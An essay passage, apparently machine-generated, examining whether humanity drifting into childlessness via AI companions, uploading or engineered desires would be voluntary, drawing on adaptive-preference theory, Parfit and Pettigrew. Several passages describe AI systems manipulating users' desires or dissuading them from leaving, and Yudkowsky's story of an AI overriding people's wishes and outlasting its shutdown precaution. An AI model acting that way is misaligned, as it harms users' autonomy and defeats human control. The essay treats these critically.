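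Another approach is to define intention in a way that doesn't require a human mind, so that it can apply to AI systems. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a proposal that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This distinguishes a chatbot that happens to upset someone once from one that systematically upsets people when they try to leave. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses a similar idea to identify systems that reliably act on an incentive to manipulate, but maintains that designers remain responsible for what they build. For legal purposes, *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests that intent could also be inferred from the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or from effects the makers could have foreseen.

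Intention matters more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether the user's choice was voluntary. Suppose two apps use the same messages to persuade two similar women to stop dating. A cynical executive wrote the messages for one app, and an algorithm found them by trial and error for the other. The executive deserves more blame, but the women have the same beliefs and desires and are equally able to question them. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* notes that one family of theories explains lost responsibility by how an influence bypassed someone's capacities, without mentioning a manipulator. On these theories, an app can undermine a woman's choice whether or not anyone meant it to.

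### The four routes compared

The three kinds of theory give different verdicts on the routes to contented extinction.

| Route | Acceptable alternatives | Endorsement | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companions | Voluntary, unless people choose them only because they would otherwise be unbearably isolated | Voluntary for contented users, but not for those who wish they could stop | Doubtful if users would reject the attachment once they knew how the app created it |
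| Games and virtual worlds | Voluntary while a decent life outside them is possible | Voluntary for people who want to be absorbed, but not for those who never consider it | Usually voluntary if people can resist the urge to play and can think critically about it |
| Uploading | Voluntary for healthy people, but not for those who do it only because they are dying | Voluntary if wholehearted, even if people are wrong about surviving | Voluntary if people weighed the evidence, but doubtful if a system tricked or pressured them |
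| Engineered preferences | Voluntary if people could still have children and no longer want to | Voluntary, even if the engineering also produced the approval | Voluntary if people asked for the change, but not if someone secretly overwrote their settled values |

The theories differ most on engineered preferences. If someone secretly removed a woman's wish for children and she was happy afterwards, her later choice to remain childless would be flawed only under the historical theories. That choice so clearly results from what was done to her that it is hard to accept a theory that ignores the interference. But a woman who could not have children might ask for the same procedure to end years of grief. If she understood it and had a bearable alternative, her choice would be voluntary under all three kinds of theory.

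A choice to be childless is probably voluntary only if the person has a decent alternative, understands well what the choice involves, and has desires that they accept and can still question. Jon Elster's worry that people lower their hopes when their options are limited is another reason to consider a person's alternatives together with how their desires formed.

### Free choices that leave everyone worse off

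Even if every choice met all these conditions, the result might be one nobody wanted. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that a share *x* of people have left the search for a human partner and have AI companions instead. The more people leave, the harder it is for the rest to find someone. Looking for a human partner is worth 10(1 − *x*) − 2 to each person, where 10 is the benefit when everyone else is looking and 2 is the cost of the search. A companion is worth 3, however many other people have one. Looking for a partner is the better choice when

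10(1 − *x*) − 2 > 3,

which is true when *x* is less than one half.

| Share with companions | Value of looking for a partner | Value of a companion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 |
| A quarter | 5.5 | 3 |
| Half | 3 | 3 |
| Three-quarters | 0.5 | 3 |
| Everyone | −2 | 3 |

Two outcomes are stable. If everyone is looking for a partner, each person gets 8, and anyone who left for a companion would get 3. If everyone has a companion, each gets 3, and anyone who went back to dating while the others didn't would get −2. Everyone prefers the first outcome, but once they are in the second, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. This can happen without anyone being deceived, pressured or wrong about the numbers.

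Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model of teenagers and phones contains a similar trap. In both cases, something has to start the shift, because the first people to leave are worse off for it. Companies might give companions away for a year, or people might leave because they wrongly expected others to do so. Better companions would also make the shift easier. If a companion is worth *c* instead of 3, looking for a partner is no longer the better choice once *x* reaches (8 − *c*)/10. For a companion worth 6, that is only a fifth of the population, but each person would end up 2 points worse off rather than 5. If a companion were worth more than 8, everyone would prefer the outcome in which all have companions, and there would be no trap.

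The illustration also shows how voluntary choices can make later ones non-voluntary. Suppose that anything worth less than 0 is unacceptable in Olsaretti's sense. Looking for a partner falls below 0 when more than 80 per cent of people have left. People who leave when 50 to 80 per cent have already gone still have an acceptable alternative, but prefer a companion. Some of the last 20 per cent may leave only because they have no acceptable alternative. They are in Daisy's position, except that other people's choices removed the acceptable alternative.

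A company could bring this about on purpose without changing the minds of the people it affected. The Stanford entry on manipulation retells Joel Rudinow's story of a man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward and convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit him. He gets his way with her by changing her situation rather than by tricking her. In the same way, a company could give free companions to the most sought-after single people and wait for everyone else to find dating hopeless.

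The trap is less secure than it looks from the numbers, because not everyone looks for a partner in the same place. If the members of a religious community date only each other and none of them leaves, looking for a partner is still worth 8 to each of them, whatever outsiders do. Other people could escape by agreement. A dating service might ask its users to promise to start looking for a partner again if at least 60 per cent of people make the same promise. Nobody would risk anything by signing, and at 60 per cent looking for a partner would be worth 4, which is more than a companion is worth. If people understood the offer and still refused it, their refusal would be much better evidence that they preferred companions than the fact that each of them had one.

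### What collective consent would require

Agreeing to have no children is different from agreeing that humanity should end. A fishing village can use up its fish even though each fisherman agreed only to his own catch. In an accepted ending, people have consented to childless lives, and at most they don't mind that humanity ends as a result. Humanity could consent to that outcome only if people knew where their choices were leading and had some way to choose a different outcome together. The dating service is a small example of how they might make such a choice.

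A majority vote for extinction would not be enough. Majorities can settle many things for a whole community, such as where to build a road, but few people think a majority may decide whether the rest can have children. If 90 per cent voted for extinction, that would show only what those people wanted. Requiring unanimity would not entitle one dissenter to make others have children for the sake of her own child's future. But they shouldn't stop her having children, and perhaps they should help keep open the clinics and schools that any parent would need.

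If people respected that claim, humanity would probably survive. If 99.9 per cent of 8 billion people were content for humanity to end, the other 0.1 per cent would number 8 million, 200 times the highest estimate of the smallest population that could persist. These people could continue without anyone else if they could find one another and form communities. Extinction would then require either almost complete agreement or something that kept the dissenters from having families, such as the partner trap. In the second case, extinction would happen without the dissenters' consent, even if nobody had forced them.

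Children raise a harder problem because they would bear the greatest costs of a decision that adults had made. If births stopped this year, today's children would be among the last people alive, with nobody younger to look after them. Parents often choose for their children, but usually on the understanding that the children will be able to choose for themselves later. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this a child's right to an open future. The youngest could start having children again during the roughly thirty years between reaching adulthood and the end of their childbearing years. But this would be a real choice only if the adults had preserved the necessary skills and institutions and had not engineered the children's desires.

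On the slower path, most of the people involved would be born long after the decline began. In a society with hardly any families, they would need a realistic way to have one before remaining childless without complaint could count as tacit consent. David Hume raised a similar objection to arguments from tacit consent in 1748. He compared a poor man who stays in his own country to someone carried onto a ship while asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on board doesn't mean that this person has consented to the captain's authority.

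They would also need to be able to want a family. Mele's condition doesn't help here, because people who grew up with these values have no earlier ones to overwrite. But he discusses an imaginary woman, Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values. She has chosen none of them, yet Mele argues that they could still be her own if she were able to shed any of them. Children who grew up with AI companions would be in a similar position. Their lack of interest in having a family could be their own if they were able to lose it when they found good reason to.

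It would be hard to tell whether people raised with AI companions could question what they had learned to want, since people who never change their minds may be unable to or may have no reason to. One test would be to raise some children in each generation without companions and among large families, and to make sure that the two groups got to know each other well. If adults moved in both directions, that would suggest that they could question what they had learned to want. If hardly anyone who grew up with companions left, while many of the others joined them, it would still be unclear whether companions offered a better life or one that was harder to leave.

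## Are these adaptive preferences?

People who cannot find a partner sometimes stop wanting one. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, meaning a want that has changed to fit a person's limited options, and many distrust such wants. If the last generations were content to be childless only because family life was no longer available to them, their contentment would be weak evidence that they were living well.

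Adaptive preferences usually form after people lose an option, whereas AI companions add one. The wish for children may also be adaptive, since for most of history few women had a realistic alternative to motherhood.

### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and so decides that they are sour. Elster uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By their standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest hardly justifies keeping them from him. In the same way, a government that let family life become impossible could not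 defend itself by saying that nobody wanted a family any more.

Wants change for many other reasons, and Elster distinguishes several of them from sour grapes. Unlike sour grapes, which depends on what people can't get, addiction depends on what something does to the people who use it. Manipulation comes from outside, whereas the fox deceived himself. Learning and habit can look alike, because both tend to last after circumstances change back. Mongin (2017) gives the example of a nostalgic farmer who returns to the countryside after working in the city. He may have learned which life is better, or he may just prefer the one he was used to out of habit.

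The fox changes his wants to suit his options. Ulysses does the opposite when he has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens' song. Elster calls this precommitment, and another example is a man who has a vasectomy in case his resolve later weakens. Both processes can occur together, since people who marry deliberately give up other partners and may then lose interest in them without trying to. Few of us would find that suspicious.

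Some people want things more because they can't have them. If families became rare, this "counteradaptive" tendency might make a few people keener to have one, which would slow any drift towards extinction.

The most important contrast is with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists do. Elster thinks this is compatible with autonomy. He suggests that planners usually come to think better of what they have, whereas people like the fox think worse of what they lack and often overshoot. For example, a single woman who had planned her character might still find children delightful, while one who had overshot might find families contemptible. Mongin points out that nobody has tested this idea and that mixed cases would make it hard to test. A soldier who asks to go to the front to become braver has planned his character,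 but the fighting may harden him more than he intended.

### What makes a want one's own

Elster thinks sour grapes undermines autonomy, but he never finds a definition of autonomy that satisfies him, so he treats autonomous desires as whatever is left after setting the suspect ones aside. Colburn (2011) objects in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why sour grapes undermines it.

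Elster offers some tentative criteria. If people most want something they can't have, we can presume that their wants are autonomous, since they haven't adjusted them to what is available. A want is suspect if people reverse their ranking of two options when the range of options changes. Mongin shows that these criteria can conflict. In Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution, workers came to want a fairer industrial society that they couldn't have, which suggests autonomy. But they also reversed their ranking of the old rural life and the industrial life they got, which suggests the opposite.

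The criterion about reversals is still useful for AI companions. Suppose a woman prefers having a family to living alone. She then gets an AI companion and prefers it to both. This isn't a reversal, because she still prefers having a family to living alone. If she also came to prefer living alone to having a family, the companion's appeal would not be enough to explain the change.

This criterion is less useful for later generations, who might never have seen a large family. Mongin doubts that people can always rank possibilities they have no prospect of experiencing. Later generations' lack of interest in children would not be a change of mind, though it could still be adaptive if they had formed it to fit the only life available to them.

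Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. He argues that people don't decide for themselves when their preferences have a covert cause, meaning a cause that could not explain the preference if they knew about it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. Someone who learns that the adverts are the only reason he wants ice cream must either find another reason, such as the taste, or see the desire as an unwelcome craving.

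Similarly, once the fox realises he called the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them, he can't go on calling them sour for that reason. Colburn doesn't condemn every unconscious cause, since people rarely decide to feel hungry or sleepy. But character planning can't have a covert cause, because the planner knows what she is doing and why. This gives Colburn the clear distinction he thinks Elster lacks.

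### Deprivation and basic flourishing

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distrust adaptive preferences for a different reason. Their capability approach judges how well people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes Sen's observation that someone who is hungry, ill and homeless may still score highly for happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies".

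Nussbaum accepts that this approach means disagreeing with many people about their own lives. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, she says that her list of central capabilities includes many things that women through the ages have not wanted for themselves. But a capability is an opportunity that people need not use. A person who fasts may eat as little as a person who starves, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. By the same reasoning, a childless woman has lost a capability only if she couldn't have had a family, for example because she could find neither a partner nor a clinic. In that case she has lost it even if she doesn't miss it.

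In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the philosopher Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that make basic flourishing difficult, and that people might change after examining them and living in better conditions. Khader denies that they must be irrational or unconscious. For example, a woman may knowingly go hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs.

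A preference for not having children would not by itself be adaptive in Khader's sense, because many childless people flourish. A man who speaks only to his AI companion and hasn't seen a friend for months might have an adaptive preference for being alone, if company would change his mind. His childlessness would be one effect of that preference.

### Defenders and sceptics

Adapting our preferences is often sensible. Someone who longs all her life for a thing she can't have will be unhappier than someone who learns to want something else. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that we can tell the good ones from the bad by how people judge their own preferences.

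Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, agrees that adapting one's preferences can be wise, and can even help oppressed people survive, but he thinks it usually involves a bad kind of reason. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to get yourself to believe it but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the pain of longing for children is a reason to stop longing for them, but it does not show that having children would be bad.

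*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* describes another mistake, in which people keep the same reasons but change what they mean by them. For example, a woman might want a family for the closeness. After years with a companion, she might come to use "closeness" to mean a pleasant chat every evening and conclude that she has what she always wanted.

Other philosophers worry more about how people use the label "adaptive preference". When disabled people say that their lives are good, others often reply that they have merely adapted. Elizabeth Barnes has argued against dismissing them this way. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ...” Reasoning?*, quotes her comparison with the 1950s, when most people thought it common sense that being gay was worse than being straight. Childless people also hear that they are fooling themselves, often from people who have never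 considered that someone without children might be happy.

Dale Dorsey takes no position on whether the standard examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. The hungry wife's preference may be bad simply because hunger is bad for her, however she came to have it. If Dorsey is right, adaptation doesn't make a childless life worse, though it could still make people's satisfaction with that life less reliable as evidence of how good it is for them.

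### Does the label fit AI companions?

Ruth, a hypothetical woman, wants two children at 25. She would prefer a family to an AI companion, and a companion to nobody. So few men are still dating that she gives up looking at 28 and starts spending her evenings with an AI companion. At 36 she says she doesn't want children and wouldn't want them even if she met the right man.

The last part of her answer is crucial. Enoch imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She has too little talent for composing, so she takes her second choice, philosophy. Her preference becomes adaptive only if she now thinks philosophy would be better even if she could compose. Likewise, Ruth's preference wouldn't be adaptive if she still wanted a family most but settled for a companion.

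Enoch also excludes cases in which an option has merely become harder to obtain. A fox who could reach the grapes only by exhausting himself might sensibly leave them alone while admitting that they are sweet. Couples who have no children because housing is expensive are often like this fox.

People can also become happy with a situation without coming to prefer it. Enoch cites Peter Railton's report that people with permanent colostomy bags are happier than they had expected to be, and happier than people whose bags are temporary. Yet they would prefer to live without one. A last generation might likewise be cheerful about having no children and still wish it could have had them, so its happiness would not show that people wanted to be childless.

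Ruth's preference is adaptive because partners became scarce before she stopped wanting a family. If men had still been eager to date her and she had enjoyed the companion more, she would have gained an option without losing one. The change might then be due to learning, if the companion had helped her discover that she liked a quiet life. If she kept using it while enjoying it less and less, addiction would be a better explanation. If it had criticised every man she mentioned, the explanation would be manipulation. The remedies differ too, since having more available partners would do little for someone with an addiction.

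The same AI companions could produce both adaptive and non-adaptive preferences. The first people to give up dating for a companion gain an option and can still date, so their preference isn't adaptive. The last people to do so have the companion too, but hardly anyone is left for them to date, and if they then stop wanting to, their preference is adaptive. Both groups might still describe their lives in the same words.

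The label fits some of the other routes better than others. A person who asks for a drug to remove her wish for children is planning her own character, while someone who secretly puts the drug in her food is manipulating her. Uploads who could no longer have children in the ordinary way might adapt their preferences to that loss.

### The wish for children has a history too

Ruth's earlier wish had causes that she didn't choose either. Natural selection favoured people who wanted sex and cared for their infants, whether or not parenthood made them happy. Custom added pressure, mostly on women. Enoch quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that custom taught women to think marriage "the one thing needful". A woman with no property, profession or contraception who longed to be a mother may have been in the fox's position, wanting the only life open to her. If so, falling birth rates may partly show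 women losing an adaptive preference. A defender of contented extinction can fairly ask why we should trust the earlier wish more than the later one.

Enoch's account makes this question harder to answer, because he argues that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice has shaped them. Laws that kept women poor and dependent were unjust, but if the men around Ruth simply preferred their companions, perhaps nobody wronged her. On this account, a great-grandmother's wish for ten children might have been less autonomous than Ruth's wish for none.

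However, the argument from evolution doesn't favour the new preference. Natural selection also gave people the desires for company, praise and comfort that attract them to AI companions. If an evolved origin discredits the wish for children, it also discredits these desires and most others.

The argument from social pressure is stronger, but it applies to some people much more than others. Many women still want children in countries where they can earn a living, use contraception and remain childless without disgrace. Because these women have alternatives, their wish deserves more trust than the wish of a woman who had none. A preference for childlessness would likewise deserve more trust if it persisted where partners were easy to find and parents had plenty of help.

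So the wish for children has no special authority just because it came first. This is a good answer to anyone who treats that wish as the natural state from which AI has led people astray. But doubts about the old preference don't make the new one any less suspect.

### Testing Ruth's change of mind

One way to tell whether Ruth has adapted is to see whether her change of mind is reversible. If she stopped wanting children because partners were scarce, the wish might return when partners became easy to find. She has also gained a companion, so a careful test would change only one of these conditions at a time, for a year or so.

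| | Ruth keeps the companion | Ruth gives up the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Partners stay scarce | This is her present situation | If the wish returns, the companion was suppressing it |
| Partners become easy to find | If the wish returns, she had adapted to the shortage | If the wish returns only here, both changes mattered |

Suppose Ruth moves to a town where many men still date, keeps her companion and within a year is talking about having a baby. That would be strong evidence of adaptation. If the wish never returned, she might have learned something about herself, settled into a habit or grown older, and the test wouldn't show which. If she were 50, restoring her options would be much harder. If the wish came back in her first week without the companion, it might be a wish for company rather than for a child.

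Another test is whether Ruth, if she understood the change, would endorse it both before and after it happened. At 36 she is glad to have lost the wish, but at 25 a truthful description of her future would have dismayed her. This disagreement is weak evidence, because people often dread changes that turn out well, but agreement would be more informative. If Ruth had said at 25, "If I never meet anyone, I hope I stop minding", her later contentment would be something she had hoped for, and close to character planning.

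This test is hard to make fair. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know what being a parent is like before becoming one. It would be easier to ask only how Ruth feels now, as Bruckner's approach suggests, but she would pass that test too easily. Enoch points out that the woman who goes hungry for her husband may completely approve of her preference, and he thinks this makes her less autonomous.

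Colburn's account suggests testing whether a person keeps the preference after learning what caused it. Ruth has always said that she lost interest in children because they are noisy and dull. Her old messages show that she used to love looking after her nephews and stopped talking about children a few months after she gave up dating. If she reads them and says, "I lost hope, then I stopped minding, and I'm glad", she now holds the preference knowing its cause. If she can keep it only by insisting that children were always dull, its cause was covert.

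This test is more demanding than asking whether she feels alienated from her past, because she has to accept the true explanation, not just be untroubled by it. But clever people easily find new reasons for what they already believe, and it is hard to tell whether those reasons are sincere or just convenient.

Someone who relies on an objective list of goods would look at Ruth's life instead of her history. She is healthy, likes her job and sees her sister every week, so nothing in her life is at odds with basic flourishing in Khader's sense. It is hard to believe that parenthood belongs on the list, because every happy childless person would then be missing a basic good, including those who had every chance to have children. Close relationships are a more plausible addition, and if they belong on the list, it matters whether a companion that can't need anything from Ruth is really close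 to her.

The tests therefore give different results. Her change of mind is reversible, she would have dreaded it at 25, and she may or may not accept its cause, but her life is going reasonably well. Reversibility and awareness of the cause are the best guides to whether she adapted, though the list is a better guide to whether she is worse off.

Her wish at 25 deserves the same scrutiny. She had a job and contraception, so motherhood was not her only option. Suppose she also knew how badly her mother wanted grandchildren, and still wanted children. Then her early wish passes the test of awareness more clearly than her later preference does, because of her own circumstances and not because wanting children is natural.

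### What the label would establish

If Ruth's preference is adaptive, her saying that she doesn't want children is poor evidence that she is better off without them, because she might have said the same even if a family would have made her life much better. She may still be better off childless, but to find out, we would have to look at how her life is going as well as what she now prefers.

We can doubt a preference without dismissing it. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers on the subject are willing to ignore adaptive preferences altogether. According to Begon, calling a preference adaptive can mean that it is a poor guide to what is good for someone, or that it is a poor guide to what society owes them. The second meaning doesn't imply that the person is irrational. Even if Ruth is right that she is happier without children, her town should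 not close its fertility clinic just because women like her have stopped asking for it.

Enoch gives two reasons for caution about overriding people's preferences. The first is that people can be sovereign over a choice, meaning they have the last word on it. Ruth keeps the last word however she came by her preference, and anyone who took away her companion for her own good would be denying her that. The second is that she would lose her best remaining option without gaining a partner, which in Enoch's phrase would be "adding insult to injury". He thinks the case against interfering may be weaker when injustice has shaped a preference, but he is tentative about what governments should do. They would struggle to tell which preferences were adaptive, and trying to find out might itself be morally wrong. In Ruth's case, it would involve reading her private messages.

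It would be safer to give her more options, such as a dating service whose users all agree to start looking at the same time. If Ruth joined and found that she wanted a family after all, she could try to have one. If she still didn't, there would be less reason to doubt her preference. Similarly, a whole generation's contentment with being childless is weaker evidence of good lives if people have never had a realistic chance of a family, but this gives nobody the right to make them have children.

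## Does getting what one has been shaped to want make a life go well?

Suppose Ruth could easily have had a family after all, and she still prefers her AI companion. Her preference isn't adaptive, because she never lost an option. But the companion created the wish it now satisfies, and it is unclear whether satisfying such a wish does her any good. If it does, an AI system could keep improving people's lives just by giving them strong desires that are easy to satisfy.

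### Parfit's addict

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines that someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and the rest of your life will go on as before. You would probably prefer not to be addicted and would always regret it, but only mildly.

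Parfit calls a theory "summative" if it adds up all of a person's satisfied desires and subtracts the unsatisfied ones. Such a theory implies that giving you the injection does you a favour. If each morning's satisfied desire counts for 10 points and each day's regret for −2, you gain 8 points a day, or 87,600 over thirty years. Parfit finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree.

Ignoring desires that people would rather not have could avoid the result, but someone in great pain would also rather not have their strong desire for it to stop. If we ignored that desire, we would have to say that the pain wasn't bad for them. Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You already took the morning cravings into account when you preferred not to be an addict, so they don't count again, and the injection makes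 your life worse.

This works well for people who regret their attachment to an AI companion, such as Chen and Hiniker's interviewee who wished he had never needed one. However strongly he wanted to talk to it each evening, doing so did not give him the life he wanted. Parfit's addict, too, would prefer a life without the drug whether or not he became addicted. But Ruth's companion has changed how she wants her life to go as well as what she wants each evening, so her global preferences now favour the companion too.

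### Do satisfied new desires add anything?

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, goes further than Parfit. He argues that, other things being equal, having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as never having had it. On this view, called antifrustrationism, all that matters is avoiding frustrated preferences. Satisfying the addict's desire for an injection each morning therefore doesn't make the addict's life better, and only the regret affects how well it goes.

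On Fehige's view, a company can't improve Ruth's life by making her want a companion and then supplying one. It can only expose her to a new risk, since she would be miserable if the service closed. But removing a desire can do some good, because a woman who has no chance of having children is spared frustration if she stops wanting them. So the view gives no special protection to the wish for a family, and favours removing that wish when it can't be fulfilled.

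Fehige's view is harder to accept for other desires. A girl who learns to love music and hears it every day seems to have gained something. Li, in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, makes a narrower claim that allows for this. He imagines Mary deciding whether to try a drug that she would then crave every morning. She has a reason not to try it if her dealer has no steady supply, but a free and endless supply would give her no reason to start. Li thinks people can still have good reasons to acquire a desire, either because it helps with something they already want or because its object is valuable in itself, like knowledge or beauty. The girl could have the second kind of reason to learn to love music.

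Li also suggests why people might be right to welcome a desire they had no reason to acquire. He illustrates his account with the view that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for people who actually exist. The equivalent view about desires is that only actual desires can count. Before Mary tries the drug, her future craving is merely possible, so it gives her no reason to start. Once she has the craving, satisfying it is good for her. Similarly, Ruth could be right to value her companion now, even if "you'll want it and you'll have it" was a bad reason to start using it.

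Companions also differ from the drug in these examples in that people enjoy them. Ruth might therefore have a good reason to start using one, but that reason would be the pleasure, not the satisfaction of her desire.

### Ruth's ratings before and after

Suppose that at 25 Ruth can either look for a husband, and would certainly find one, or take up a companion that she knows will change what she wants. She rates each life out of 10, and we also know how she would rate both lives after the change.

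| | Family life | Life with the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's ratings before the change | 8 | 3 |
| Ruth's ratings after the change | 4 | 9 |

Before the change she prefers family life by 5 points, and afterwards she prefers the companion by 5. A simple way to choose is to rate each life by the preferences she would have while living it. Family life then scores 8 and life with the companion scores 9, so by this method she should let the companion change her. The AI system in Carroll's model gained by converting Bob for much the same reason.

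One problem with this rule is that it favours whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy. Parfit discusses John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. If a company could make Ruth rate that life at 10, the rule would rank it above the other two, but family life would rank first if the company could make her rate that at 10 instead. The scores measure how well each life would fit the preferences that come with it, and a powerful enough AI could arrange a good fit for almost any life.

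The rule also assumes that a 9 after the change is worth more than an 8 before it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes how decision theorists measure the value someone places on an outcome. They assign numbers to the best and worst outcomes, then find a gamble between those two that the person likes as much as the outcome being measured. If Ruth is indifferent between having a family and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, having a family scores 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. But the numbers at the ends of the scale are arbitrary. If the companion made Ruth more generous with all her ratings, so that each later point was worth only 0.8 of an earlier one, her later 9 would be worth 7.2 earlier points, and family life, at 8, would score higher.

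Parfit suggests comparing how strong a person's preferences would be in each life. He imagines choosing between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*, knowing he would never regret either choice. If we asked only which evening he preferred afterwards, each would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. But if he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have read the play, reading the play gives him the better evening. Ruth would prefer whichever life she had by the same 5 points, so this method doesn't show which life is better for her. At 50 she might say she was very glad to have chosen the companion, but she would have said the same about a family if she had chosen one.

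### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew became interested in such choices because he spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He preferred to keep his time with friends, but had seen other people's priorities change when they became parents. He proposes treating a person as a group of selves with different values. The present self makes decisions for the group, and the value of an outcome is a weighted average of how the selves who live through it rate it.

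Let *w* be the total weight of Ruth's selves from before the change, so that those from after it have a weight of 1 − *w*. If she chooses family life and her values stay the same, all her selves rate it at 8, so the average is 8. If she chooses the companion, the average is

3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*,

which is more than 8 only if *w* is less than one-sixth. The simple rule, which gave the companion 9, ignores her earlier selves altogether. If the earlier and later selves have equal total weight, the companion scores only 6.

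Which life Ruth should choose depends on how she weights her past, present and future selves. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew says she must give some weight to future selves, because her decision affects them, and may give a bit more to her present self. She must also give some to past selves if they made sacrifices that put her where she is now. He leaves the exact weights open. Suppose she treats each year of her life as a separate self with equal weight. With one present self and fifty future ones, the companion scores about 8.9 and she should choose it. If she also counts ten past selves who went without holidays to save for a family home, the companion scores about 7.9 and family life scores slightly higher.

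Pettigrew's proposal explains why Ruth's objection at 25 should count even if she will later be glad, though it doesn't settle her choice. It gives less protection to people who have had companions since childhood. They have no earlier selves who wanted a family, so *w* is zero, and the proposal gives the same answer as the simple rule.

An alternative is to follow the preferences Ruth would like to have. But the companion could also change which preferences she would like to have, just as the implant made a woman approve of losing her wish for children. Pettigrew also sees no principled reason why such higher-order preferences should override the others.

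Ruth's values might also change because she learns what is really valuable. New parents often say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family, and some philosophers take this literally. Ruth might say that her companion taught her the value of a quiet life. If she learned this from years of experience, her later ratings deserve more trust than her earlier ones, whereas a change caused by a pill would have taught her nothing. Pettigrew rejects this approach because he finds it implausible that there is one correct set of values for everyone to learn.

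### Objecting now and being glad later

Many people are willing to judge whether an influence was good for someone by what that person later thinks of it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. A cafeteria that lists healthy food first is nudging its customers. Roughly, a nudge passes the test if people who thought about it clearly afterwards would judge that it had left them better off.

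Pettigrew, following an objection by Paul and Sunstein, argues that the test fails when a nudge changes what people value. Suppose a man prefers to be childless, but a government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is delighted that he adopted, so the nudge passes. Yet the government has changed his goals instead of helping him achieve them. An app that nudged Ruth away from having a family would pass for the same reason.

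In another of Pettigrew's examples, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about 40. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child, wouldn't exchange it for any other, and will be glad she didn't wait. But this is a bad reason not to wait, because her gladness would come from her attachment to that child and wouldn't show that she had made the better choice. Ruth could be glad of her companion in the same way after talking to it for years. Parents' gladness is equally poor evidence that childless people are missing something.

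Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) describes a conflict between present objections and future happiness on a much larger scale. A programmer has asked an AI to make people happy, with 107 precautions, one of which stops it from tampering with their minds. The AI becomes extremely powerful and decides that men and women can never make each other as happy as specially designed partners could. It sends all the men to Mars and all the women to another distant place, and creates ideal partners for everyone.

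Stephen Grass, a happily married father, wakes up on Mars next to a beautiful woman who was made for him. He is horrified. The AI admits that he isn't really mistaken about anything, but predicts that people will be considerably happier after about a week. One precaution shuts the AI down once 90 per cent of humanity has asked it to die. Humanity soon reaches that threshold, but everything the AI has done stays in place.

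The AI changes Stephen's surroundings and leaves the new partner to change his desires, much as a companion app might. If the AI is right that he will be happier, a hedonist has to accept that it has made his life better. But Stephen doesn't love his wife, Helen, merely because she makes him happy, so the promise of greater happiness with someone else doesn't answer his objection. Pettigrew's method still gives some weight to the Stephen who wants Helen back, even if a later Stephen would not.

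Yudkowsky stipulates that people adapt this easily, so the story isn't evidence that they would. The new world is also attractive in other ways, since the AI has ended ageing and lethal violence. Some readers said they would prefer it to our world, and Yudkowsky wondered how bad a utopia would have to be before people stopped defending it. One reader suggested a variant in which the AI splits up every couple and matches people with human partners who suit them better. That still seems wrong, which suggests that much of the horror comes from the AI overriding people's wishes rather than from the artificial partners. In a contented extinction, people might drift towards artificial partners over decades without anyone overriding their wishes, so the story is weaker evidence that they would be worse off.

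### The experience machine and virtual lives

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not just experience doing them, and because we want to be a certain kind of person and to have contact with a reality that people haven't made. If he is right, more matters to us than how our lives feel from the inside.

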